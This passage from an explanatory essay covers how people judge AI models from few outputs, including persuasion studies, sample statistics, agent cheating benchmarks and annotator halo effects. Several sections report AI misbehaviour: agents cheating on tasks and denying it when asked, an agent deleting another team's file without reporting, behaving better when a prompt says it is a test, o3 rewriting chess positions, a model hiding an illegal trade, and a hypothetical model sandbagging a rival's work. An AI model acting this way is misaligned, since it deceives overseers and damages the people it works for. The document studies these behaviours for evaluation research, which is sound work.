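Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the adviser, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking did somewhat better. The researchers paid nothing for correct answers, so participants had little reason to try hard, though the instructions warned them that the adviser might be wrong.

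#### Compared with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant acting as adviser. Everyone received feedback. People ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83 per cent of conversations and with the human advisers in 65 per cent. These figures cover all five conversations, including those where the two sides agreed from the start.

Before GPT-5 had any record, it persuaded people in 83 per cent of opening conversations that began with a disagreement, compared with 50 per cent for human advisers. On the last question, a perfect record raised GPT-5's rate only to 90 per cent, while a record of two right out of four lowered it to 55 per cent. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and is lost rather than gained. A good record barely helped human advisers, who persuaded people 51 per cent of the time after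 four right answers and 45 per cent after two.

Part of the difference must come from what the advisers wrote. The humans were ordinary members of the public who often had to defend an answer they hadn't chosen. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Being proved right may not help an adviser much if their explanation made no sense. Nobody tested GPT-5 against a physics teacher, who would have been a tougher rival.

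#### Mistaken or deceptive

Participants also rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements came from honest error, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them, which was the true explanation. In the first experiment, where people had feedback, those with the unhelpful adviser rated error at 5.7 out of 7 and deception at 5.9. Both ratings were 4.9 for an adviser that was right half the time, and they were 4.3 and 4.2 for the helpful adviser. People who saw more wrong answers rated both explanations as more likely, but hardly distinguished between the two.

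They had some evidence that could have helped. An adviser who knows nothing and guesses between two options will be wrong four times in a row only one time in 16, so four wrong answers out of four suggest that the adviser knows the right answers and is hiding them. But the researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong, so an honest adviser with the same misconceptions could also have missed all four.

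Without feedback, the ratings were less consistent. In the second experiment, people thought the unhelpful adviser was less likely to be mistaken than the one that was right half the time, and their ratings of deception didn't differ significantly. In the third, people rated the unhelpful adviser as more deceptive than the helpful one, perhaps because of something in its manner, but it still persuaded nearly half of them.

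### How people over-react to some errors and miss others

Parents lost interest in a chatbot after two strange answers, while students kept following an adviser that had been wrong four times. This difference makes sense because an error can lower someone's opinion of a model only if they notice it and feel sure it is an error. People can recognize errors on easy questions, because they know the answers, and in replies that are plainly off topic. These are also the errors that people take as signs of low ability under human projection.

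Raters are much less likely to notice errors on hard questions, and these errors can even raise their estimate of the AI's ability. A fluent wrong answer to a hard question looks correct, and through projection raters treat success on hard questions as the best evidence of ability.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose the invented pupils from earlier are two AI models, one able and one weak, which fail 50 and 80 per cent of hard questions. Suppose also that a reader notices only one in ten of those failures. The reader will see nothing wrong with 95 per cent of the able model's answers (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) and 92 per cent of the weak model's (1 − 0.8 × 0.1). Finding no fault in one answer should raise the probability that the model is the able one only from 50 to 51 per cent. A reader who assumes the answer is correct will raise it to 71 per cent.

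"Over-reaction" here means giving too much weight to an error because it looks odd or easy to avoid. Someone can over-react in this way, revising their general view of a chatbot more for a silly mistake than for a serious one, and still revise it too little overall. Biswas and colleagues' participants revised their views only half as much as they should have, even when they saw every error.

A rater who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word can be certain it made a mistake. But the same rater may read a wrong explanation of how two drugs interact and think better of the chatbot because the explanation seems clear and thorough.

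## What a few outputs can show about a model

Suppose a rater reads ten answers from a chatbot and finds nothing dishonest in any of them. If the ten answers are a fair sample of what the chatbot writes, basic probability theory can show how often it could still be lying. Experiments on raters can't show this, because it depends on the chatbot.

### What ten clean outputs rule out

Let p be the share of a model's outputs that contain some kind of misconduct, such as a lie. If the outputs are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest rate they can't reject:

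p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

At 95 per cent confidence, a single clean output rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Ten clean outputs lower that bound to about 26 per cent. A chatbot that lied in a quarter of its answers would still pass a ten-answer check about one time in 18. A hundred clean outputs lower the bound to 3 per cent, and 300 lower it to 1 per cent.

The 26 per cent figure is an upper bound, not a best guess. A rater who knows that similar chatbots rarely lie has good reason to expect a much lower rate, but that reason comes from knowledge of the other chatbots rather than from the ten answers.

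One bad output shows that a model can produce them, but gives only a rough idea of how often it does. If one output in a sample of ten is bad, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 39 per cent.

### Measured rates of cheating

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, usually with software tools. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

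The table applies the formula to five of the 20 models. The rate for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Gray Swan's page, and the other four rates come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance that ten runs show no cheating | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing some |
|---|---|---|---|
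| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 92% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 66% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 43% | 36 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | under 0.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | under 0.1% | 4 |

A handful of runs is enough to detect a model that cheats half the time, but nearly useless for telling the best models apart. If someone thinks an unnamed model is equally likely to be GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, ten clean runs should raise their probability that it is GPT-6.2 Astra only from 50 to 58 per cent.

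The published rates are estimates too. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8 per cent would mean exactly one cheating run. Some scenarios probably had more variants, because 4.1 per cent of 125 isn't a whole number. Even so, the lowest scores probably come from very few cheating runs, and the order of the top few models could easily change if Gray Swan repeated the test.

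All these calculations assume that the reader notices every instance of misconduct. If a reader catches only half of it, ten outputs that look clean are compatible with a misconduct rate of up to 52 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, faced this problem when it measured cheating in its own evaluations. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It used another language model to check the full record of reasoning and actions in each run. The institute tested this monitor on cases of cheating that people had already identified, but it still calls its results lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some cheating.

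Asking the model is no substitute for such checks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks would not admit to cheating when asked.

### Why more of the same isn't enough

The assumption of independence often fails, because outputs from similar prompts tend to resemble each other. Suppose a model always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the other 24, so its average rate of cheating is 4 per cent. Someone who picks one scenario at random has a 96 per cent chance of seeing no cheating, whether they run it ten times or 300 times. Running ten different scenarios once each lowers that chance to 60 per cent.

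After 300 clean runs, the formula gives an upper bound of 1 per cent. That bound is correct for the scenario this person tested, but the average over all 25 scenarios is four times higher.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a short investigation, suggests that real models can be this uneven. On a benchmark still in development, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the environments, but often enough in two to average about 10 per cent. Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, averaged about 30 per cent. Yet the two models tied at 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's test. A cheating rate therefore describes a model on a particular set of tasks, and even a comparison between two models can change with the tasks.

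Small changes to a single task can also change a model's behaviour. In an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The post calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. If they hold up, good behaviour in tests that the model can recognise as tests could be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

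There is also evidence that cheating in one setting can be a warning about others. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that a model that cheats when little is at stake may do worse when the stakes are higher. InternetUA mentions August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour. So it is reasonable to worry about a model's wider conduct after seeing it cheat at a coding exercise. How much to worry depends on whether the cheating and the more serious misbehaviour have a common cause, which the output alone seldom reveals.

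#### A limit that more data can't remove

Even unlimited observation of an agent in one setting may not settle what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that an idealised agent's behaviour in one setting only partly determines its behaviour in a new one. The agent always chooses the action it expects to work best, and it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where it was observed. An observer can sometimes rule out certain actions if they know exactly what has changed, but can't rule out any if they know only that something has. Watching the agent in several settings narrows the range of what it might do.

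Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease affected by blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how each treatment works in ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues describe two possible accounts of the disease that predict identical results in ordinary patients under either treatment. For patients on the extra drug, a different treatment is better under each account. Nobody can tell from the AI's record which account it relies on, or therefore which treatment it will recommend for these patients.

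On one common definition, a decision is fair if the outcome would have been equally good had the person belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues use the same approach to prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair in this sense.

These results are about guarantees, so they allow for every explanation that fits the observations, even far-fetched ones. Someone who knows more about how the AI works can rule out some of those explanations and predict more. Most new situations in everyday use also resemble old ones, so a chatbot that has explained a hundred news stories well will probably explain the next one well.

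### When a chatbot describes itself

Raters can sometimes use a chatbot's own description of its character as evidence. A chatbot may tell a user that it values honesty or tries to stay calm, and researchers have given models the same personality questionnaires that psychologists give to people.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether such self-descriptions predict behaviour. They gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-control, then tasks adapted from psychology. One task used a card game to measure risk-taking. Another measured sycophancy by checking whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. People with more self-control tend to take fewer risks, and more agreeable people tend to give way to others. The researchers checked whether the models showed these and similar links.

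Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the direction expected from humans, when chance would give 50 per cent. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82 per cent of its links in the expected direction.

Training models to follow instructions made their questionnaire answers more consistent, so a model's answers could consistently fit the same personality even if its behavior did not. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on whether it gave way to users.

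Models may still have stable tendencies despite these results. A model might reliably avoid risks in the card game and reliably give way to users without those habits going together as they do in people. Part of the analysis also looked for links within a single model across small changes in prompt and randomness. Such links would be hard to detect in a very stable model because its behavior would vary little. Han and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the results may not apply to them. The study does undermine using a chatbot's description of itself as agreeable to predict what it will do.

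### How accurately people judge a model's traits

People who read a chatbot's conversations may describe its personality more accurately than the chatbot does. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) gave 100 copies of GPT-4o different personalities by listing adjectives such as "timid, silent, unsociable" in their instructions. Each copy answered a questionnaire about itself and acted out everyday scenes with other copies of GPT-4o, which played its friends, relatives or colleagues and then rated its personality.

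The self-descriptions correlated with the assigned personalities at .93 or higher. Sixteen people also read five conversations each and rated the character in them. Their ratings correlated with the self-descriptions at .79 for extraversion, .63 for agreeableness, .47 for conscientiousness, .22 for neuroticism and −.25 for openness. Their agreeableness ratings correlated more strongly with those of the AI observers (.85) than with the self-descriptions.

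For one character, Ethan, the self-rating and the observers' ratings differed. Huang and Hadfi had assigned him the lowest possible level of agreeableness, and he rated himself 1.7 out of 5. In the conversation, though, he offered his mentor some cautious advice and apologised that it wasn't much help. The AI observers rated him 3.0 on average, which seems to fit what he said better.

With only 16 human ratings, a correlation below about .5 could easily be chance, so the study provides little evidence about openness, conscientiousness or neuroticism. The human raters and the AI observers also judged the same kind of conversation, so they could have misread it in the same way. Extraversion is probably the easiest trait to judge from a few conversations because talkativeness is visible in the text. Honesty is often not visible there, because a reader has to know the truth to spot a lie.

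#### Predicting what instructions will do

In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), eighty Americans wrote instructions for a chatbot that would support someone through difficult times. Before the chatbot had said anything, they estimated how far it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and humour.

The researchers compared these estimates with activity inside the model, a small version of Meta's Llama. They had the model write responses that showed a trait and responses that showed its opposite, and recorded its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Subtracting the average for the opposite from the average for the trait gave a direction, b. If a is the activation at the end of a participant's instructions, the score for that trait is

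s = (a · b) / ‖b‖,

which measures how far a points in the direction of b.

Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. Participants who saw a chart of the scores before chatting ended up trusting their chatbot more than those who hadn't seen it, but were no more confident that they could predict its unintended behaviour.

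People's estimates rose and fell with the scores for every trait, with a correlation of .68 for empathy. They therefore had a fair idea of which instructions would produce more empathy and erred mainly about the amount. The error in amount is harder to establish, because the researchers had to put a 0–10 rating and a measure of internal activity on one scale. They acknowledge that this conversion may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were. They also did not count how often the finished chatbots flattered anyone or said something false, so the study compares people's expectations with a predictor of behaviour rather than observed behaviour.

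#### The complaints about lost empathy

In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and thousands of users protested that newer models were colder. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They sent identical scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotional scenarios, such as a recent bereavement or a lonely person growing attached to the chatbot. They ran each scenario five times with each model, and an automated judge scored all 2,100 responses from 1 to 10.

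| What the judge scored | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not significant. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis, but more likely to give advice better left to a professional. Some serious failures did not show in the averages. When a 17-year-old described a history of self-harm, GPT-4o missed the crisis early in the conversation in two of the five runs. A person who tried that scenario once would have had a 60 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

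Keeman and Keeman's evidence doesn't quite support their conclusion that users had misdiagnosed what changed. The scoring system belongs to the first author's company, and nobody had compared its scores with those of human clinicians. The hidden instructions told every model to "be warm", which could have evened out the difference users noticed. GPT-5-mini was also the smallest model of its generation, and many of the people who complained may have been comparing GPT-4o with a larger model. Users who had talked to GPT-4o for months may have been right about its tone even if they were wrong to call the difference empathy.

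Experts can also give a favourable overall rating to a response that has specific weaknesses. Keeman and Keeman cite a study in which therapists rated advice without knowing who had written it, and judged GPT-4's about as empathic as a human expert's. When the advice was scored against detailed criteria, GPT-4 was weaker at picking up on a client's mixed feelings and at keeping appropriate boundaries.

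### Trying a model on one's own tasks

Many people choose a model by trying it on a few of their own tasks and seeing how it feels to use, which is called "vibe-testing". Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 people about it, nearly all of them AI specialists or other technical workers. Of the 51, 82 per cent had tested models this way, and 86 per cent had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

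To test whether such impressions could be right, the researchers invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and rewrote standard coding problems as each user might phrase them. Three AI judges then compared the models' answers to each version from that user's point of view. A correct answer always beat an incorrect one; otherwise, the judges considered qualities such as clarity and tone.

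For the beginner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3 per cent of comparisons on the original problems, but in 77 per cent on versions rewritten to fit the user. Rewording the problems without fitting them to the user raised the figure only to 6 per cent. For the advanced developer, GPT-5.1's win rate fell from 91 per cent on the original problems to 58 per cent on the fitted ones. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained more, like a tutor. A beginner who judged the two models by the original problems would probably have picked the one that suited them less.

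Only six graduate students checked these results. They mostly agreed with the AI judges about the original problems, but their verdicts on the rewritten ones were inconclusive, so the evidence for the reversal comes from the AI judges.

Still, the results fit the earlier point about context. Ten of a programmer's own tasks are a better sample of that programmer's future use than ten benchmark questions. They may be enough to reveal a difference in style that appears in nearly every answer. But ten outputs are too few to show that a model never cheats, whoever picks them, and one person's verdict may not help a colleague who asks for different things.

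### The dispute over anecdotes

Researchers, like users, draw conclusions about a model's character from striking outputs. Much of the argument is about "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the model's developers or users wouldn't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

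When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and her trainers thought she had invented the phrase. They had not counted the meaningless combinations she might also have produced. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was mostly a repeated request for an orange.

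Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in exaggerated terms. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind to get past a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

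The criticism about controls is harder to answer with better reporting. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, which could just mean that models follow instructions. Other experiments give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing some problems and shutting itself down, and count it as resisting shutdown if it keeps working on the problems. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which the model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, the shutdown story is what made the original result seem alarming.

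They also object to mentalistic words, such as "pretending" or "willing", that imply beliefs and desires. They argue that a model can play many roles, and that playing a gangster doesn't show what an actor would do off stage.

#### What anecdotes can still establish

A paper about a model that made an illegal trade and then hid it from its manager says that it rests on a single example, offered as an "existence proof" and not as evidence of how often this happens. That is a fair use of one output, because a rare event can matter. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations and has a million conversations a day, it will misbehave about a hundred times a day. But if users post only the strangest of these conversations online, readers will see the hundred and not the rest, so they can't work out the rate.

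Bellot and colleagues give a reason to keep some mentalistic language. We can say that a bear hibernates as if it believes that cold weather makes food scarce, and this helps us predict what the bear will do as the climate changes. Calling a model deceptive is similarly useful if it helps us predict what the model will do next. The actor comparison is also weak because a gangster on stage has a prop gun, whereas an agent with access to a company's files can delete them whether or not it is playing a part.

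Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming is possible in theory, and say they want better methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously. They also accept some of the evidence. One study found that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of its games against a strong chess program, and they agree that this justifies saying o3 often cheats. Their own institute later tested models for cheating in a way that meets several of their demands, using a stated definition, an automated monitor and prompts that never asked a model to cheat.

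#### A tendency that single outputs would hide

An anecdote can also suggest what to test. Suppose a developer's staff notice a few cases in which a model gave up early on coding work for a rival company, and suspect that it was holding back. They could split a large set of coding tasks at random and name the rival as the customer in only one half. If the model completed 20 per cent of the tasks in that half and 30 per cent in the other, then with enough tasks, the random split would make it unlikely that the rival's tasks were just harder.

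Such a comparison would show that the customer's name made a difference, but not what, if anything, the model intended. It would also provide the kind of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. The test of Fable 5.2 with and without a line about benchmarks was an actual comparison of this kind.

Nobody could detect the imagined gap from one answer, because the model leaves 80 per cent of the rival's tasks incomplete but also 70 per cent of the others. If an annotator initially thinks the model is equally likely to be holding back or working normally, seeing one incomplete task should raise the probability of holding back only from 50 to 53 per cent. Detecting the gap with an 80 per cent chance of success takes roughly 300 independent tasks in each group.

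## One impression colouring separate ratings

Researchers can also test for a halo effect by randomly assigning each annotator a friendly or a curt version of the same facts and comparing the marks for accuracy. This follows the design of Nisbett and Wilson's films of the Belgian instructor.

### Why correlated ratings prove little

A correlation between annotators' existing ratings isn't enough to show a halo, even though those ratings would be easier to study. The qualities being rated may really go together, as Nisbett and Wilson pointed out about ratings of people. With answers, the same skill can make a model more likely both to explain the answer clearly and to get it right.

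Suppose an annotator rates an answer's clarity as C + H and its accuracy as A + H. Here C and A are the answer's real qualities, and H is what the annotator's general impression adds to both ratings. If H is unrelated to C and A, the covariance of the two ratings (how far they rise and fall together) is

cov(C, A) + var(H).

Someone who has only the ratings can't tell how much of an accuracy rating comes from the rater's overall impression. An experiment can isolate that effect by changing an output's tone while keeping its actual accuracy the same. Any change in the accuracy ratings must then come from the overall impression.

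*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports a high correlation that can be explained without rater bias. Scores for data integrity and for correct execution correlated at .74 across 210 attempts at consulting tasks. An agent that uses the wrong figures will usually get the wrong result, so even perfect graders would produce a high correlation. Each of the five criteria still contributed to the decision to accept or reject the work.

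### Answers to the wrong prompt

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an early demonstration of a halo effect in AI annotation. Its first study used 900 outputs: news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four models wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. Crowdworkers checked each output for ten types of error, including false statements, self-contradiction, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A different group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

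The researchers also showed annotators some pairs of answers from the same model in which one answer was a decoy, written for a different prompt. A decoy deserves low marks for relevance, but it is no more likely than any other answer to state something false or contradict itself.

Annotators rated the decoy below the response paired with it more than 97 per cent of the time, so they were paying attention. They rightly marked decoys as less relevant and less faithful to the request, and did not mark them down for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they reported more factual errors and self-contradiction in the decoys. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly decide a response is bad and then think it more likely to contain errors.

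Some annotators may have misunderstood the question. If a description of a kettle appears under a request about a lamp, "holds 1.7 litres" could look like a false statement about the lamp. Annotators had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request and to pass a correct but irrelevant answer on both factuality and contradiction, but some may not have absorbed them. The comparison also assumed that different texts by the same model were equally accurate on average. Showing the same text under its own prompt and under the wrong one would have avoided that assumption.

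Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while false statements and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects. That could mean people care less about accuracy than about getting an answer, or that they often fail to notice when an answer is wrong.

Overall scores were also more closely related to the errors when people had checked for errors first than when they gave only an overall score. Adding a checklist to an annotation form may therefore change the overall preferences that the form collects.

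### Confident wording and missed errors

The second study tested whether an answer's manner affects how many errors people find in it. Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to be assertive, to be cautious and uncertain, to use simple language as if talking to a child, or to use complex language like an expert. They also collected answers without these instructions, for a total of 1,500 outputs. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, checked for errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity.

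Telling a model to sound confident may change the facts it states as well as its tone. The researchers therefore checked 300 examples themselves and compared the error rates they found with those the crowdworkers found. The table shows the percentage of outputs that each group marked as having an error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Repetition: crowdworkers | Repetition: researchers |
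|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Be assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 1.2 | 10.5 |
| Use simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Use complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 3.2 | 15.2 |

Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the researchers found more in the assertive answers. The error rate crowdworkers reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of the researchers' rate for assertive ones.

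The researchers' percentages are consistent with groups of only 48 to 60 outputs, so the difference between 24.6 and 12.5 per cent is probably 14 faulty answers against 6. That is too few to establish that assertive instructions make models less accurate. But the evidence of bias doesn't depend on that claim, because crowdworkers would have been wrong to report fewer errors in assertive answers even if both kinds had been equally accurate. A bigger worry is that the people who checked the facts had also proposed the hypothesis and could see which answers sounded assertive.

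Raters can miss a factual error without a halo effect. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60p for each pair of answers, and their median pay came to over £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Someone without time to check a claim has to guess, and may misread a confident tone as a sign of knowledge.

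Repetition is better evidence because readers can see it on the page. The researchers found it in 10.5 per cent of assertive answers and 15.2 per cent of complex ones, while crowdworkers reported it in 1.2 and 3.2 per cent. This is closer to the case of the Belgian instructor, whose students could see his face but still judged it by how much they liked him. The numbers are again small, with fewer than ten repetitive answers in each group.

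However, assertiveness did not significantly change how often crowdworkers reported contradiction, irrelevance or bad formatting, and complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors they reported.

### Assertiveness and overall quality

Across the outputs, ratings of assertiveness correlated with overall quality at .68, and ratings of complexity at .53. The quality scores came from different people, so no one person's general impression of an answer could have produced both ratings. But it is hard to tell what caused what. People may prefer an assertive manner, or a good answer may come across as assertive.

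This is harder to interpret because crowdworkers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a persuasive answer is more or less one that people think well of. They also tended to rate simply worded answers as less assertive, so the two correlations partly measure the same thing.

The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause and effect. Assertive instructions slightly raised perceived quality, and cautious ones produced the lowest ratings. However, the cautious instruction also made models refuse 24 per cent of requests, compared with 3.5 per cent without it. It may also have made the remaining answers less useful, in which case people had good reason to rate them lower.

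Hosking and colleagues then asked whether training on human preferences makes models more assertive. They compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, with four other models, including Cohere's Command 52B. Cohere had fine-tuned its model on preference scores without reinforcement learning. At a given level of quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive than the others, and Command 52B seemed the least assertive.

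The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF may raise assertiveness more than quality. The models also differed in size, maker and training data, any of which could explain the gap. Two of the three researchers worked for Cohere. The comparison does show that a model can get good ratings without sounding so sure of itself. It is weaker evidence on whether annotators generally reward confidence, which large preference datasets can test more directly.

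### A newer test with the reasoning held fixed

All the models in those studies are now old, and the hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) controlled the content much more tightly in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed each of 800 Americans one picture of a social situation, with a short description, an AI's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

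OpenAI's GPT-4V, a model from 2023, wrote the reasoning. The researchers left some of it sound and edited the rest to contain one flaw, either a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They also swapped a few words to make the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "clear"). The model's age matters less here because the researchers chose both the errors and the tone.

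Participants reported an error in 50.4 per cent of hedged explanations, 47.0 per cent of neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of confident ones. These figures appear to include the sound explanations, since people caught the planted flaws about 58 per cent of the time on average. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement.

This agrees with the earlier finding that people report fewer errors in assertive text. But the confident tone had no detectable effect on participants' trust in the system or their agreement with its verdict. If a general good impression had led them to report fewer errors, we might expect trust to rise too. Park and colleagues instead conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinise the reasoning less. People who missed a planted flaw trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.1 against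 3.2 out of 7), while those who reported an error trusted it less (2.0).

The verdict seems to have affected how people judged the reasoning. When the reasoning was sound, 4 per cent of participants reported an error if the verdict matched the one in the researchers' source dataset, and 27 per cent did if it was the opposite. This may be a halo effect, but someone who is sure that a conclusion is wrong also has good reason to suspect a mistake in the argument for it.

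In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report that evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, bias and consistency over three rounds of judging answers from anonymised chatbots. The evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. The researchers did not hold one quality fixed while varying another, so the study is better evidence that evaluators find these distinctions hard than of how much one impression changes another.

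### People and language models as raters

A language model might rate the qualities more independently than people do. In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of AI tutors' feedback on computer science assignments. Their form had 16 items, such as whether the feedback was specific, had a motivating tone, suggested next steps or contained false statements. Three researchers scored 200 pieces of feedback. The team then trained a version of GPT-4.1 on some of those scores and used it to rate 2,000 pieces.

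Several of the human scores rose and fell together, while most pairs of GPT-4.1's scores were almost unrelated. Qian and colleagues liken the human pattern to a halo effect. They see the model's more independent scores as an advantage, because an encouraging tone would be less likely to hide a factual error.

The study did not vary one quality while holding another fixed, so the correlations between the human ratings could be accurate. A tutor that identifies a student's weaknesses may well also suggest how to fix them. The two sets of scores also covered different samples of feedback, from partly different AI tutors.

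GPT-4.1 gave almost everything high marks for content, with averages between 91 and 99 out of 100 for the ten tutors. Scores that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly, however the rater arrived at them, so GPT-4.1's low correlations don't show that it was good at telling the qualities apart.

Pooling three people's scores may also have raised the human correlations. After a joint trial on 16 examples, the researchers divided the remaining feedback among themselves. If one scored more generously than the others, that person's share would have had higher scores on many items at once, even without a halo effect.

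A fairer comparison would have people and models score the same texts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did this with student essays that trained human raters had already scored separately on several traits. Because an essay can be good in several ways, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the rater's severity and the trait's difficulty. He then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across traits. If a rater's marks for organisation and style tend to be higher than predicted on the same essays, this suggests a halo effect.

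Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that models showed a stronger halo effect than people, but it used different essays and scoring forms for the two groups. When he compared them on the same essays, the result reversed. On one set, the typical language model had a leftover correlation of .19, while the two human raters had .36 and .47. On another set, the typical model had .37 and the people had .53 and .59.

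Yet the same human raters had scored between .00 and .26 when Sunkavalli fitted the statistical model to their ratings alone. The joint fit included 11 language models and only two people, so the language models probably had the most influence on its estimate of each essay's quality. A person who disagreed with them about an essay would then have unexpected scores on several traits, which would look like a halo. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether people or language models have the bigger halo.

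Language models can show something like a halo effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers had a language model assess business models and varied a line naming a supporter. Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk rather than an unknown person shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points, even though the business model was the same. Some of that shift could be reasonable, since a successful investor's support might be real evidence that a business is sound.

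### Asking annotators to explain their choices

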